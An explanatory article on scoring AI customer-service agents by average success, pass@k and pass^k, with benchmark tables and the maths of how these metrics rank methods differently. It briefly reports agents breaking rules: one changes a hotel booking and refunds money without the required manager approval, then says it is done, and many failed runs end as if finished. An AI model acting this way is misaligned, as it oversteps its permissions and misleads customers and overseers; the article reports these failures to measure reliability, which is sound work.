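With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the simulator, the reported success on τ-bench's airline tasks rose from 62% with one rehearsed attempt to 78% with four and 86% with 16. On retail tasks, it rose from 67% to 79% and 89%. With a simpler simulator, which predicted each response from a fixed prompt without looking anything up, success on retail tasks was only 19% with 16 attempts.

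A cheaper option is to compare possible next steps before the agent takes one. In *Reinforced Agent*, Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh (2026) had GPT-4o generate five candidate responses at each step of a τ²-bench conversation and a second GPT-4o choose among them. Average success across the three domains ranged from 47.3% to 53.8%, depending on the instructions and selection method, compared with 48.7% for the agent alone. Choosing before acting avoids damage from the rejected candidates, but the result still depends on how well the second model chooses.

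Rehearsal also has to account for the customer, whose replies aren't in the database. Mei Davis, for example, chooses between the return and the exchange only after she hears how much each would save. The agent could ask her first and rehearse only the remaining steps, or it could rehearse with a model playing her part and risk that the real customer answers differently.

A company that builds such a system can directly score the agent, simulator and selector as a single method, because together they deliver one result to each customer. The method's average success includes the selector's mistakes, which the agent's pass@16 leaves out.

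## The case for ranking by success in every one of k tries

When nothing checks an agent's work before it takes effect, the customer gets the result of the agent's only attempt. Customers who ask for the same refund under the same policy should get the same answer. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k to measure this consistency. They argued that customer service, unlike code generation, needs an agent that behaves consistently over millions of conversations, however each customer words the request.

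*ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletarì, 2026) describes a traveller who asks a support agent to change a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a deluxe room. Company policy requires a manager's approval first. In 15 of 20 attempts, an agent based on the model Qwen3.8-27B changed the room without approval, refunded money and told the traveller it was done. If at least one of the other five attempts passed, pass@20 for this task would be 1. The task's pass^20 is 0, which better describes an agent that usually breaks the rule.

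### Estimating pass^k by counting groups of passes

Suppose again that a task has n trials, of which c pass. A group of k trials contains only passes if all k come from the c passes. There are C(c, k) such groups out of C(n, k), so the estimate for the task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k).

If c is smaller than k, the estimate is 0. An agent that passes six of eight trials on a task gets a pass^4 estimate of 15/70, or 0.21, for that task. The benchmark's pass^k is the mean of these estimates over all tasks. The formula is unbiased, like the matching one for pass@k.

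The shortcut (c/n)^k gives 0.32 for the same six passes, and its estimates are too high on average. Take a task with p = 0.5, two trials and k = 2. The trials produce no passes a quarter of the time, one pass half the time and two passes a quarter of the time, so the true value is 0.25. In these three cases the group formula gives 0, 0 and 1, and the shortcut gives 0, 0.25 and 1. Weighted by how often each case occurs, the group formula averages 0.25 and the shortcut averages 0.375.

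The reason is that c/n varies from one experiment to the next, and taking a power raises the lucky results by more than it lowers the unlucky ones. For k = 2, the shortcut's expected value is exactly

p² + p(1 − p)/n.

The second term is the variance of c/n, which shrinks as n grows, so a method can look more consistent merely because someone ran it fewer times. With the corresponding shortcut for pass@k, extra trials make a method look better.

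### From gpt-4o to Claude Opus 5

In 2024, gpt-4o's average success rate on τ-bench's retail tasks was 61.2%, but its rate of success in all eight of eight tries was just under 25%. Yao and colleagues concluded that agents of that generation were too inconsistent for real customer service.

Microsoft's Thinkingbox benchmark, released in August 2026, repeats the test with newer models and more trials. Its 507 tasks, described in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), cover retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. They work much like τ-bench's tasks, except that in 30 of them a judging model also checks the agent's final message. The first results covered 12 models, and the November update covers 18. Each model attempted every task 20 times, for 10,140 trials per model.

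| Model | Average success | Published pass^20 | Tasks passed 20 times out of 20 | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks never passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 241 (47.5%) | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 30.6% | 128 (25.2%) | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 22.0% | 82 (16.2%) | 358 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 231 (45.6%) | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 68 (13.4%) | 408 | 31 |
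| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 38 (7.5%) | 415 | 54 |

Claude Opus 5 has the highest average and the highest pass^20 of the 18 models, but its score still falls from 66.50% on average to 47.53% on pass^20. Kimi-K3, the best of the models with publicly released parameters, falls from 57.37% to 17.60%.

Li and colleagues calculated the published pass^20 figures with the shortcut (c/n)^20 instead of the unbiased estimate. When n and k are both 20, the unbiased estimate is the share of tasks that the agent passed all 20 times. They chose the shortcut because a task passed 19 times counts as zero in the unbiased estimate, which therefore barely separates the weaker models. However, the shortcut has a large upward bias. A task with p = 0.9 has a true pass^20 of 0.12, but with 20 trials the shortcut gives 0.26 on average.

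GPT-5.4's results show the size of the effect on real data. In August, Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* reported a pass^20 of 25.25% for GPT-5.4. The revised paper reports 30.62%, although the model's average success and the number of tasks it passed 20 times are unchanged. For Claude Opus 5, the published figure equals the unbiased estimate, so the table's third column mixes two formulas. With the unbiased estimate, Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 2.0 points instead of 0.6, and Kimi-K3 drops to 13.4%.

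A smaller k would have given weaker agents some credit without a biased formula. With 20 trials and k = 4, for example, the unbiased estimate for a task with 15 passes is 0.28.

Technical faults also lower pass^20, because Li and colleagues count a server error as a failed trial. In a separate check of the simulated user, they sampled 9,157 conversations, 63 of which ended in a technical error. If errors occurred at that rate on every task, an otherwise perfect agent would pass all 20 trials of a task 87% of the time.

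### Why pass^20 is so far above zero

The drop from 66.5% to 47.5% is far smaller than one would predict from the average alone. Claude Opus 5 passed 241 of the 507 tasks in all 20 tries. If its success probability had been 0.665 on every task, its pass^20 would have been 0.665²⁰, or about 0.0003, and it would probably not have passed any task 20 times.

The explanation is the variance of p across tasks. Claude Opus 5 nearly always passes some tasks and nearly always fails others. It had mixed results on only 160 tasks, and on those it passed about 60% of the trials. The gpt-4o agent of 2024 showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. If its p had been 0.612 on every retail task, its pass^8 would have been 2% instead of nearly 25%.

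GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average success, but Kimi-K3 is much less consistent. It passed some trials and failed others on 408 tasks, compared with 129 for GPT-6 Astra. About 70% of GPT-6 Astra's failed trials were on tasks it never passed, compared with 14% for Kimi-K3. Predicting an agent's next result on a task from a single earlier trial would therefore usually work for GPT-6 Astra but would often be wrong for Kimi-K3.

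An agent can pass a task in all 20 trials and still fail it later. With p = 0.95, it would pass all 20 trials 36% of the time. So some of the 241 tasks probably have a p below 1, and Claude Opus 5 would fail a few of them in another 20 trials.

### Consistency that includes consistent failure

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured whether repeated runs of a task end the same way, whether in success or failure. Their consistency score for a task is

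(2p − 1)²,

with the observed share of passes in place of p. It is 1 when p is 0 or 1, and 0 when p is 0.5. A task with p = 0.8 scores 0.36. The score for a benchmark is the mean over tasks.

This score has a simple relation to pass^k. Since (2p − 1)² = 1 − 4p + 4p², averaging over tasks gives

consistency = 1 − 4 × (average success − pass^2).

An agent therefore loses points only for the drop between one trial and two. An agent that fails every trial of every task has no drop, so it gets a perfect 1 even though its pass^k is 0. In Thinkingbox, the model MiniMax-M2.5 comes close to this case, having failed every trial on 504 of the 507 tasks. Its pass^20 is 0, but its consistency score would be at least 0.99.

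Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on 26 τ-bench airline tasks, chosen to exclude those with known faults, and on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant work such as web research. They set the temperature to 0 where the models allowed it. Their reliability score combined consistency with how well an agent copes with tool faults and reworded instructions, and how well its stated confidence predicts its success. Over that period, accuracy rose steadily, but reliability improved only a little, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Consistency of outcomes remained low even for the newest models.

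Some of the slow progress is to be expected from the formula. If a better model raises p on a hard task from 0.2 to 0.5, its consistency score on that task falls from 0.36 to 0, although the agent has become more useful. *Key Findings*, the Princeton team's summary of its results, also reports that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. The team suggests that larger models vary more because they have more ways to attempt a task. But a weak model can also score well on consistency by failing the same tasks every time.

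The estimate is also biased upward. With five runs, a task with p = 0.5 scores 0.2 on average, although its true score is 0. The bias affects the reported levels more than the comparison between models, since every model had five runs. Still, pass^k would be a clearer test of whether agents have become more dependable at completing tasks, because an agent can't raise it by failing consistently.

### If each customer comes only once

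The main objection to pass^k is that a customer with one request doesn't need the agent to succeed 20 times, so average success is the better guide. By average success, GPT-6 Astra would complete the requests of about 583 of every 1,000 customers and Kimi-K3 about 574, despite the large gap in their pass^20. GPT-5.4 would complete about 654, so a company that chose GPT-6 Astra for its higher pass^20 would expect to fail about 70 more customers per 1,000.

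A defender of pass^k can reply that even if each customer comes only once, different customers bring the same kinds of request. If 20 customers bring the same kind of request and the agent succeeds on each with probability p, it serves all 20 with probability p²⁰. Pass^20 is the average of p²⁰ over kinds of request. It estimates the share of kinds that the agent would handle without failing any of 20 customers, whereas average success estimates the share of customers served.

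The two agents in the earlier example both average 0.50, one by always passing half the tasks and the other by passing every task half the time. If 1,000 customers bring 50 kinds of request, with 20 customers for each kind, both agents fail 500 customers on average. The first agent's failures are confined to 25 kinds of request, which the company can investigate one by one. The second agent fails across all 50, and for almost every kind, some customers get what they asked for while others with the same request don't.

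Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that approves the same refund request in three runs out of five and denies it in the other two. The customers it refuses can point to customers it approved, and the airline risks its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit. A low average wouldn't reveal this inconsistency, since an agent that wrongly refuses every such request also has a low average but treats all the customers alike.

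Average success may still be the right score for a company if each failure costs it the same amount, because its expected total cost then depends only on the average. pass^k becomes relevant when the first failure costs more than later ones. For example, a business client whose 20 new employees all need the same software access may cancel the contract after one serious mistake.

The reply also assumes that similar requests have the same p. Every run of a benchmark task uses the same customer and records, and only the conversation varies. Real customers who ask for the same kind of refund have different orders, purchase dates and payment methods. An agent might pass the benchmark task 20 times and still fail the one customer in 20 who paid with two gift cards.

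### Sending the hard requests to people

The other reply is that if an agent always fails the same requests, a company can send those requests to human staff. Rabanser and colleagues use this point, along with the fact that developers can debug a fixed set of failures, to argue that a reliability score adds information beyond accuracy.

In the Thinkingbox counts, GPT-6 Astra passed 46% of the tasks 20 times out of 20 and Kimi-K3 passed 13%, although the two have nearly the same average success. If a company let an agent handle only the tasks it had passed every time and left the rest to people, GPT-6 Astra would take over far more of the work than Kimi-K3 at a similar standard. Neither agent would be quite free of errors, because some of the perfect records would be partly luck. For a company that can sort requests this way, pass^k at a large k is a rough guide to how much work it can hand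 over.

Sorting requests is easy when the hard ones form an obvious group. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 69% of retail trials but 8% of car-insurance trials, so a company could choose not to use it for car insurance. Sorting is harder when a request the agent can handle looks much like one it can't. For example, a hotel change that needs a manager's approval may begin with the same message as one that doesn't.

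The company also has to sort requests before the agent acts, because failed runs often look finished. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed trials from 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent had called a tool that changes records and then ended the conversation normally, so someone reading only the final message would not have known to pass the case to a person.

An agent's own confidence might help, but the evidence is mixed. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task. On τ-bench, newer models' ratings generally separated successes from failures better than older models' did. On GAIA there was no clear improvement, and some of the newest models did worse. A rating given at the end also comes too late to prevent a wrong refund, unless the company holds the refund until it has read the rating.

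### How large should k be?

Published values of k usually match the number of trials that the evaluators could afford to run. Yao and colleagues reported results for k up to 8 on retail tasks, Barres and colleagues stopped at 4 for τ²-bench, and Thinkingbox uses 20. *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026) describes the Thinkingbox test as whether agents "can do it twenty times in a row", but nothing about customer service makes 20 a more natural choice than another number.

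A larger k makes pass^k stricter. For each k, the table gives the single-try success probability a task needs for a pass^k of 0.5, and the pass^k of a task that the agent passes 90% of the time.

| k | p needed for a pass^k of 0.5 | pass^k when p = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.993 | 0.00003 |

The number of customers who bring each kind of request doesn't give a single value for k, because it varies from one kind to another. A shop may get 1,000 address changes a month and two disputes about a broken lamp. At k = 1,000, an agent that handles 99% of address changes correctly has a pass^k of practically 0, though most shops would be glad to have such an agent. At k = 2, an agent that handles only 80% of them correctly gets a respectable 0.64, even though it makes 200 mistakes a month.

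At a large k, pass^k also barely rises with a task's success rate p until p is close to 1. Raising p from 0 to 0.8 adds 0.01 to the task's pass^20, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.88. Pass@k follows the opposite pattern, with nearly all of its increase at a large k coming from the first few percentage points of p. A developer who tuned an agent for pass^20 could therefore raise the score more by perfecting requests the agent already handles well than by making it useful on new ones.

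How strict a measure should be depends on what happens after a mistake. Princeton's *Key Findings* distinguishes tools such as coding assistants, where a person reviews the output and moderate reliability may be enough, from unattended customer service, where a 10% rate of unpredictable failures is unacceptable. A company that knows its tolerance could skip k and set a requirement for the share of tasks with a success probability of at least, for example, 0.98. This is Dragoi and colleagues' coverage measure with a high threshold. It is easier to interpret than pass^20, but checking it takes many trials. An evaluator would need 149 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a single task meets the 0.98 standard.

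## Why the three scores can order the same methods differently

Suppose three agents attempt the same benchmark, and we know their true success probabilities, so the scores have no sampling error. Agent A passes each task with probability 0.6, and agent C passes each task with probability 0.7. Agent B passes the same 65% of tasks on every attempt and always fails the rest. With k = 4, they score as follows.

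| Agent | Average success | pass@4 | pass^4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.60 | 0.974 | 0.130 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.650 | 0.650 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.992 | 0.240 |

From best to worst, average success ranks the agents C, B, A, pass@4 ranks them C, A, B, and pass^4 ranks them B, C, A. Agent B gets the same result on a task every time, like the earlier agent that always passed half the tasks, so its score doesn't change with k. Its rank changes because agents A and C score much higher when only one of four tries has to succeed and much lower when all four do.

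### How spread moves pass@k and pass^k

Each score is the mean over tasks of a function of p, the probability of success on a task. The function is p for average success, 1 − (1 − p)^k for pass@k, and p^k for pass^k. Average success is linear in p, so it depends only on the mean of p, whereas pass@k and pass^k are curved and also depend on how p varies from task to task.

pass@k is concave in p because its second derivative, −k(k − 1)(1 − p)^(k−2), is never positive, so it rises fastest at low p. The second derivative of pass^k is k(k − 1)p^(k−2), which is never negative, so pass^k is convex and rises fastest near p = 1.

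If an agent passes each of two tasks with probability 0.5, its mean pass@4 is 0.94 and its mean pass^4 is 0.06. If the probability falls to 0.3 on one task and rises to 0.7 on the other, average success stays at 0.5. Mean pass@4 falls to 0.88 because it drops more on the 0.3 task than it rises on the 0.7 task. For pass^4, the rise is larger than the drop, so the mean increases to 0.12.

By Jensen's inequality, among all agents with average success a, an agent with the same p on every task has the highest possible pass@k, 1 − (1 − a)^k, and the lowest possible pass^k, a^k. At the other extreme, an agent like B has pass@k and pass^k both equal to a. So average success is always at least pass^k and at most pass@k.

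The gap between pass@k and pass^k is the probability that k tries at a task include both a pass and a failure. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) treats a low pass^k relative to pass@k as a sign that success depends heavily on chance exploration. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for a fixed mean of p, any variation in p makes such mixed results less common. At k = 4, the probability of a mixed result is 0.84 for agent A and zero for agent B.

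Agents A and C never change places, because C has the higher p on every task. Dragoi and colleagues proved a more general result using coverage, the share of tasks with p ≥ t. If one model's coverage is at least as large as another's at every level t, its pass@k is at least as high for every k. The same proof works for pass^k if level t gets the weight kt^(k−1). Two agents can therefore swap places only if their coverage curves cross. B's curve crosses C's at t = 0.7. Below that level, C covers every task and B covers 65%, and above it C covers none.

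### The exact trade-off at k = 2

For a task with success probability p, the chance of at least one pass in two tries is 1 − (1 − p)², or 2p − p². The chance of two passes is p². These add up to 2p, and averaging over tasks gives

pass@2 + pass^2 = 2 × average success.

Average success is therefore always halfway between the other two scores. If two methods have the same average, whatever one gains on pass^2 it loses on pass@2. Write V for the spread, the variance of p across tasks. Since the mean of p² is a² + V,

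pass^2 = a² + V and pass@2 = 2a − a² − V.

For methods with equal averages and unequal spreads, the ranking by pass@2 is the ranking by pass^2 turned upside down.

A method with a lower average can still lead on pass^2 or pass@2 if the spreads differ enough. If method 1 has the higher average, method 2 leads on pass^2 only if its spread is larger by more than (a₁ − a₂)(a₁ + a₂), and on pass@2 only if its spread is smaller by more than (a₁ − a₂)(2 − a₁ − a₂). With averages of 0.55 and 0.45, both thresholds are 0.10, which is a large difference because the spread can't exceed a(1 − a), or about 0.25 for these methods. Method 2 can't lead on both scores, because its spread would have to be both larger and smaller than method 1's.

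### Three or more tries

With k = 3 or more, variance no longer determines how agents with the same average success rank. Suppose agent D passes half the tasks with probability 0.7 and the other half with probability 0.3. Agent E passes five-sixths of the tasks with probability 0.6 and never passes the rest. Both average 0.50, and E has the larger variance.

| Agent | pass@2 | pass^2 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
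| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.815 | 0.185 |
| E | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.780 | 0.180 |

At k = 2, pass@k and pass^k necessarily rank D and E in opposite orders. At k = 3, D scores higher on both. E's extra variance comes from tasks it never passes, which lower its pass@3, while D has the tasks with the highest p, which contribute most to pass^3.

The two scores are still linked at every k. Expanding (1 − p)^k with the binomial theorem and averaging over tasks gives

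pass@k = Σ (−1)^(j+1) C(k, j) pass^j, for j = 1 to k.

Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, write the same relation for the chance that all k tries fail. For k = 3 it becomes

pass@3 = 3 × average success − 3 × pass^2 + pass^3.

The identity also holds for the standard estimates computed from c and n. For any group of k trials, count the passes, subtract the pairs in which both passed, add back the triples in which all three passed, and so on. The result is 1 if at least one trial passed and 0 if none did. Averaging over all groups of k trials turns these counts into the identity's pass^j terms. For example, the earlier agent that passed two of five trials has an average of 0.4, a pass^2 estimate of 0.1 and a pass^3 estimate of 0. The identity gives a pass@3 of 3 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.1 + 0 = 0.9, which matches the direct count.

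Readers can therefore calculate pass@k from a paper that reports pass^1 through pass^k. This works well for small k, but at k = 20 the largest coefficient is 184,756, so the error from rounding in a published table would be far larger than pass@k itself.

### Four prompting methods on the airline tasks

*How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (Mishra, Saeidi and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways of running gpt-4o on τ-bench, with five trials per task. Function calling uses the model's built-in format for tool calls. In ReAct, the model writes out its reasoning before each action. In self-reflection, two further model calls look up the relevant policy rules and check each planned tool call against them before it runs.

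The fourth method, their own, is IRMA (Input-Reformulation Multi-Agent), which changes what the agent reads before it acts. IRMA repeats the customer's earlier messages and adds a checklist of policy rules that one model selects as relevant and a short list of tools that another model suggests. The agent is also instructed to ask follow-up questions when it lacks information that a tool call needs.

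The table shows the results on the 50 airline tasks, in percent. Mishra and colleagues published the average and pass^5 but not pass@5, which was calculated by applying the identity to their pass^1 to pass^5 scores.

| Method | Average success | pass^5 | pass@5 (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IRMA | 45.2 | 30 | 62 |
| Self-reflection | 44.8 | 20 | 74 |
| Function calling | 42.4 | 20 | 70 |
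| ReAct | 39.6 | 18 | 66 |

IRMA comes first on two scores and last on the third. The paper's summary table gives IRMA's average as 47.2, but the detailed results give 45.2, which also fits the margins in the text. Some of the gaps between methods may be noise, since there are only 50 tasks. The reversal follows from how many tasks each method passed at least once, at least twice and so on, and the five pass^k values determine those counts.

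| Method | At least 1 of 5 | At least 2 | At least 3 | At least 4 | All 5 | Total passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IRMA | 31 | 27 | 23 | 17 | 15 | 113 |
| Self-reflection | 37 | 29 | 20 | 16 | 10 | 112 |
| Function calling | 35 | 24 | 19 | 18 | 10 | 106 |
| ReAct | 33 | 25 | 18 | 14 | 9 | 99 |

In this table, the first column divided by 50 is pass@5, the "all 5" column divided by 50 is pass^5, and the total divided by 250 is average success. IRMA and self-reflection differ by only one pass in 250 trials, so they differ mainly in how their passes are distributed across tasks. IRMA passed all five trials on five more tasks than self-reflection did, while self-reflection passed at least one trial on six more tasks than IRMA did. Self-reflection beats ReAct in every column, so it ranks higher on all three scores for any k up to 5.

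IRMA's rank on pass@k also depends on k. At k = 2, it ties with function calling at 53.6%, ahead of ReAct at 51.4%. At k = 3, it is last at 58.0%, just behind ReAct at 58.2%.

On the 115 retail tasks, the three scores give the same three orders as they did for the invented agents. Function calling corresponds to agent C, IRMA to agent B and ReAct to agent A.

| Method | Average success | pass^5 | pass@5 (calculated) |
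| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Function calling | 60.5 | 26.1 | 88.7 |
| IRMA | 58.3 | 37.4 | 79.1 |
| ReAct | 51.8 | 22.6 | 82.6 |
| Self-reflection | 51.1 | 18.3 | 75.7 |

Self-reflection is last on every score here, although it had the highest pass@5 on the airline tasks. Mishra and colleagues also ran three of the methods on the airline tasks with a smaller model, gpt-4o-mini. IRMA again had the highest pass^5, at 6%, compared with 2% for both function calling and ReAct. Its calculated pass@5 was again the lowest, at 32%, compared with 46% for function calling and 42% for ReAct.

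### A possible reason for IRMA's low pass@5

One hypothesis is that the policy checklist makes the agent behave more consistently across runs. When the checklist contains the right rules, the agent follows them every time, so it always passes tasks it used to pass only occasionally. But if a rule is missing or doesn't apply, the agent makes the same mistake every time and loses its occasional lucky pass. Both effects push p towards 0 or 1 and so increase the spread.

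Mishra and colleagues ran versions of IRMA with some components removed, again on the airline tasks. They reported pass^1 to pass^5 for each version, so the identity gives pass@5 here too. In three pairs, the two versions differ only in whether they include the checklist.

| Other components | Average, without → with checklist | pass^5 | pass@5 (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory of earlier messages | 41.6 → 42.8 | 16 → 22 | 76 → 68 |
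| Tool suggestions | 42.4 → 38.0 | 10 → 16 | 74 → 64 |
| Both | 44.8 → 45.2 | 12 → 30 | 76 → 62 |

In all three pairs, the checklist raised pass^5 and lowered pass@5. In the last pair, it changed the average by only one trial. The follow-up questions are a less likely cause of the lower pass@5. When Mishra and colleagues replaced the instructions that call for these questions with ReAct's, the calculated pass@5 was 60%, slightly below the full system's 62%.

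This evidence fits the hypothesis but doesn't show what went wrong in the failed conversations. Testing it would require reading the repeated failures to see whether the same rule is missing or misapplied each time. The tool list could also contribute to the failures, since the instructions limit the agent to the suggested tools.

An older comparison shows a similar reversal between two simpler prompts, ReAct and Act, which leaves out the written reasoning. Sierra's 2024 leaderboard for the original τ-bench lists gpt-4o with both prompts on the airline tasks. Act had the higher average (36.5% to 32.5%) and the higher calculated pass@4 (66% to 48%), but ReAct had the higher pass^4 (16% to 14%). On the retail tasks, the three methods with published results (two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gpt-4o with function calling) ranked in the same order on all three scores.

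### Orders beyond the number of trials

IRMA's place on pass@k changed between k = 2 and k = 3, but five trials per task can't show what the order would be at k = 10. Singh and Singh prove that, apart from special cases, n trials per task determine pass@k only up to k = n, even with unlimited tasks. Two methods could produce the same distribution of results in every n-trial experiment and still differ at a larger k, because small values of p give similar results in a few trials.

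If a method is expected to fail a share f of tasks in all of n tries, the share it is expected to fail in all of k tries, for k larger than n, is between f^(k/n) and f. IRMA failed 38% of the airline tasks in all five trials, and self-reflection failed 26%. Even if these shares are exact, pass@10 could be between 62% and 86% for IRMA and between 74% and 93% for self-reflection. These ranges overlap, so IRMA could overtake self-reflection at ten trials.

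The uncertainty can be much greater when k is large. Singh and Singh used public data with 10,000 attempts per problem to work out what one could infer about k = 1,000 from 16 attempts. Depending on the model and problem set, the highest failure rate consistent with the 16-attempt results was from 1.5 to more than 2,600 times the lowest.

An evaluator can narrow the range by assuming a shape for the distribution of p. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (*Few Trials, Many Metrics*, 2026) fit a mixture of Beta distributions, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and calculate both pass@k and pass^k from it. They tested this on mathematics and science questions with 80 recorded trials each. With 10 of those trials, their estimates of pass^60 were off by 4.9 percentage points on average, compared with 12.0 for the shortcut of substituting c/n for p. The improvement is useful, but a five-point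 error is still larger than many of the gaps that decide a ranking. They recommend the standard estimates whenever there are at least k trials.

### Eleven models from 2026

The IRMA comparison held the model fixed and changed what surrounded it, so the averages were close together. Averages usually differ more between models. *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 323 tasks set in simulated versions of a game platform, a music service and a meeting app. As in τ-bench, the agent passes only if the final database is right. Each model tried each task three times, and the published results include all three scores. In the table, numbers in parentheses are the models' ranks. The last column is the spread, calculated from the other three with the identity.

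| Model | Average success (%) | pass@3 (%) | pass^3 (%) | Spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8 (1) | 87.6 (1) | 58.8 (1) | 0.097 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.0 (2) | 83.0 (3) | 57.6 (2) | 0.117 |
| Opus-4.8 | 68.8 (3) | 84.3 (2) | 50.8 (4) | 0.103 |
| Grok-4.5 | 66.1 (4) | 80.5 (4) | 52.3 (3) | 0.130 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.3 (5) | 71.5 (6) | 31.0 (5) | 0.114 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 50.9 (6) | 70.6 (7) | 30.3 (6) | 0.116 |
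| Hy3 | 50.2 (7) | 74.3 (5) | 26.6 (8) | 0.091 |
| Seed-2.1-Pro | 47.9 (8) | 65.3 (8) | 28.8 (7) | 0.128 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 42.6 (9) | 64.7 (9) | 22.0 (9) | 0.102 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 41.1 (10) | 62.9 (10) | 20.1 (10) | 0.100 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 34.5 (11) | 53.6 (11) | 17.3 (11) | 0.105 |

The three scores rank the models in mostly the same order. Kimi-K3 is first on all three, and the same three models come last, in the same order. Of the 55 pairs among the eleven models, 50 have the same order on every score.

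The five exceptions all involve Opus-4.8 or Hy3. Opus-4.8 overtakes GPT-5.5 on pass@3 and falls behind Grok-4.5 on pass^3. Hy3 moves above GLM-5.2 and Qwen-3.7-Max on pass@3 and below Seed-2.1-Pro on pass^3. In each pair, the model with less spread does better on pass@3 and worse on pass^3, as expected from the curves. The order also depends on k, since Opus-4.8 is still slightly ahead of Grok-4.5 on pass^2, by a calculated 57.6% to 56.7%.

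The spread column also explains why there are so few exceptions. Spreads range only from 0.09 to 0.13, while the averages cover 39 percentage points. For two models that average around 50%, a difference of 0.04 in spread can reverse a lead of at most four points at k = 2. All five reversed pairs have averages within 3.3 points of each other. The airline methods had closer averages and more varied spreads, calculated as 0.164 for IRMA and 0.113 for self-reflection.

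*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a wider split between two leading models. Its headline score gives partial credit, so it isn't average success, but the paper also reports pass@3 and pass^3, counting a trial as passed if it scored above 0.75. On the 199 tasks that all 14 models attempted, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass^3, at 70.4%, compared with 57.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Gemini was ahead by one task on pass@3, 82.9% to 82.4%.

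With three trials, every task with mixed results has either one pass or two, so Gemini's average success must be between 66.2% and 74.5%, and Opus's between 74.4% and 78.4%. Opus almost certainly had the higher average too, so Gemini's slight lead on pass@3 comes from tasks it passed only some of the time.

Ye and colleagues then made tool calls fail or respond slowly at random. As the rate of these faults rose from zero to 60%, Opus's pass^3 on general office tasks fell from 70.8% to 56.5%, but its pass@3 fell by only about four points. This also follows from the curves. If faults lower p from 1 to 0.8 on a task, pass^3 falls to 0.51 but pass@3 falls only to 0.99. Testing under worse conditions can therefore change a ranking by pass^k while barely changing a ranking by pass@k.

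### Rank changes between short and long tasks

Methods can also change order when the tasks change but the score stays the same, and this is easy to confuse with a disagreement between scores. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, ran 10 open models three times each on 396 tasks, from jobs that take a person under five minutes to jobs that take more than two hours. They report that "capability" and "reliability" rankings diverge. Both rankings use single-try success rather than the chance of repeated success, with capability measured on short tasks and reliability on very long ones.

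The paper's main example is GLM-4.5 Air, which falls from first place on short tasks, with 94.9%, to fourth on very long ones, with 66.7%. The other three leading models were within two points of it on the short tasks. A second table in the paper gives somewhat different success rates for the same models, and there GLM-4.5 Air is fourth at both lengths. In both tables, Qwen3 30B is ahead of Llama 3.3 70B on short tasks and behind it on very long ones. The first table has Qwen3 30B slightly ahead on short tasks, 75.8% to 74.7%, and far behind on very long ones, 34.3% to 54.5%.

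The paper also labels gpt-4o's 25% on τ-bench as pass@8. It is pass^8, since pass@8 can't be lower than the model's average of 61%.

Khanal and colleagues also compared the variance of success across tasks between the longer and shorter halves of the benchmark. For the four strongest models, it was 2.4 to 2.6 times as large on the longer tasks, which they attribute to capable models sometimes succeeding and sometimes failing there. However, variance across tasks is also high when a model always passes some tasks and always fails others. If such a model has average success a, its variance is a(1 − a), which grows as a falls from near 100% towards 50%. MiniMax M2.5 averaged 93.9% on the shorter tasks and 83.2% on the longer ones, and this drop alone would make a(1 − a) 2.4 times as large. The reported ratio for that model is 2.6, so most of the increase could come from the lower average, without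 any change in the model's consistency between runs.

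## What the scores show when the methods are training recipes

Developers also use these scores to compare versions of the same model before and after extra training. Training can raise a model's average success and pass^k while its pass@k stays flat or falls, and researchers disagree about whether such a model has learned anything new.

### How pass/fail rewards change a model

A common way to train agents is reinforcement learning with pass/fail rewards. In a version called GRPO, the model attempts a training task several times, often eight, and an automatic check grades each attempt 1 or 0. The software then subtracts the group's mean grade from each attempt's grade. If two of eight attempts pass, each pass gets 0.75 and each fail gets −0.25. The software then adjusts the model's parameters to make the text of passing attempts more probable and that of failing attempts less probable.

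If all eight attempts end the same way, every value is 0 and the model learns nothing from the task. The chance of getting both passes and fails is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸, which is 99% at p = 0.5 but only 8% at p = 0.01. Training therefore works mostly on tasks the model already passes sometimes, and makes its successful behaviour more frequent, an effect known as sharpening.

Sharpening can also lower p on some tasks, because the model uses the same parameters for all of them. An agent that learns to ask for a manager's approval before changing a hotel room will break fewer rules. But it may start asking when no approval is needed, and so fail a task it used to pass occasionally.

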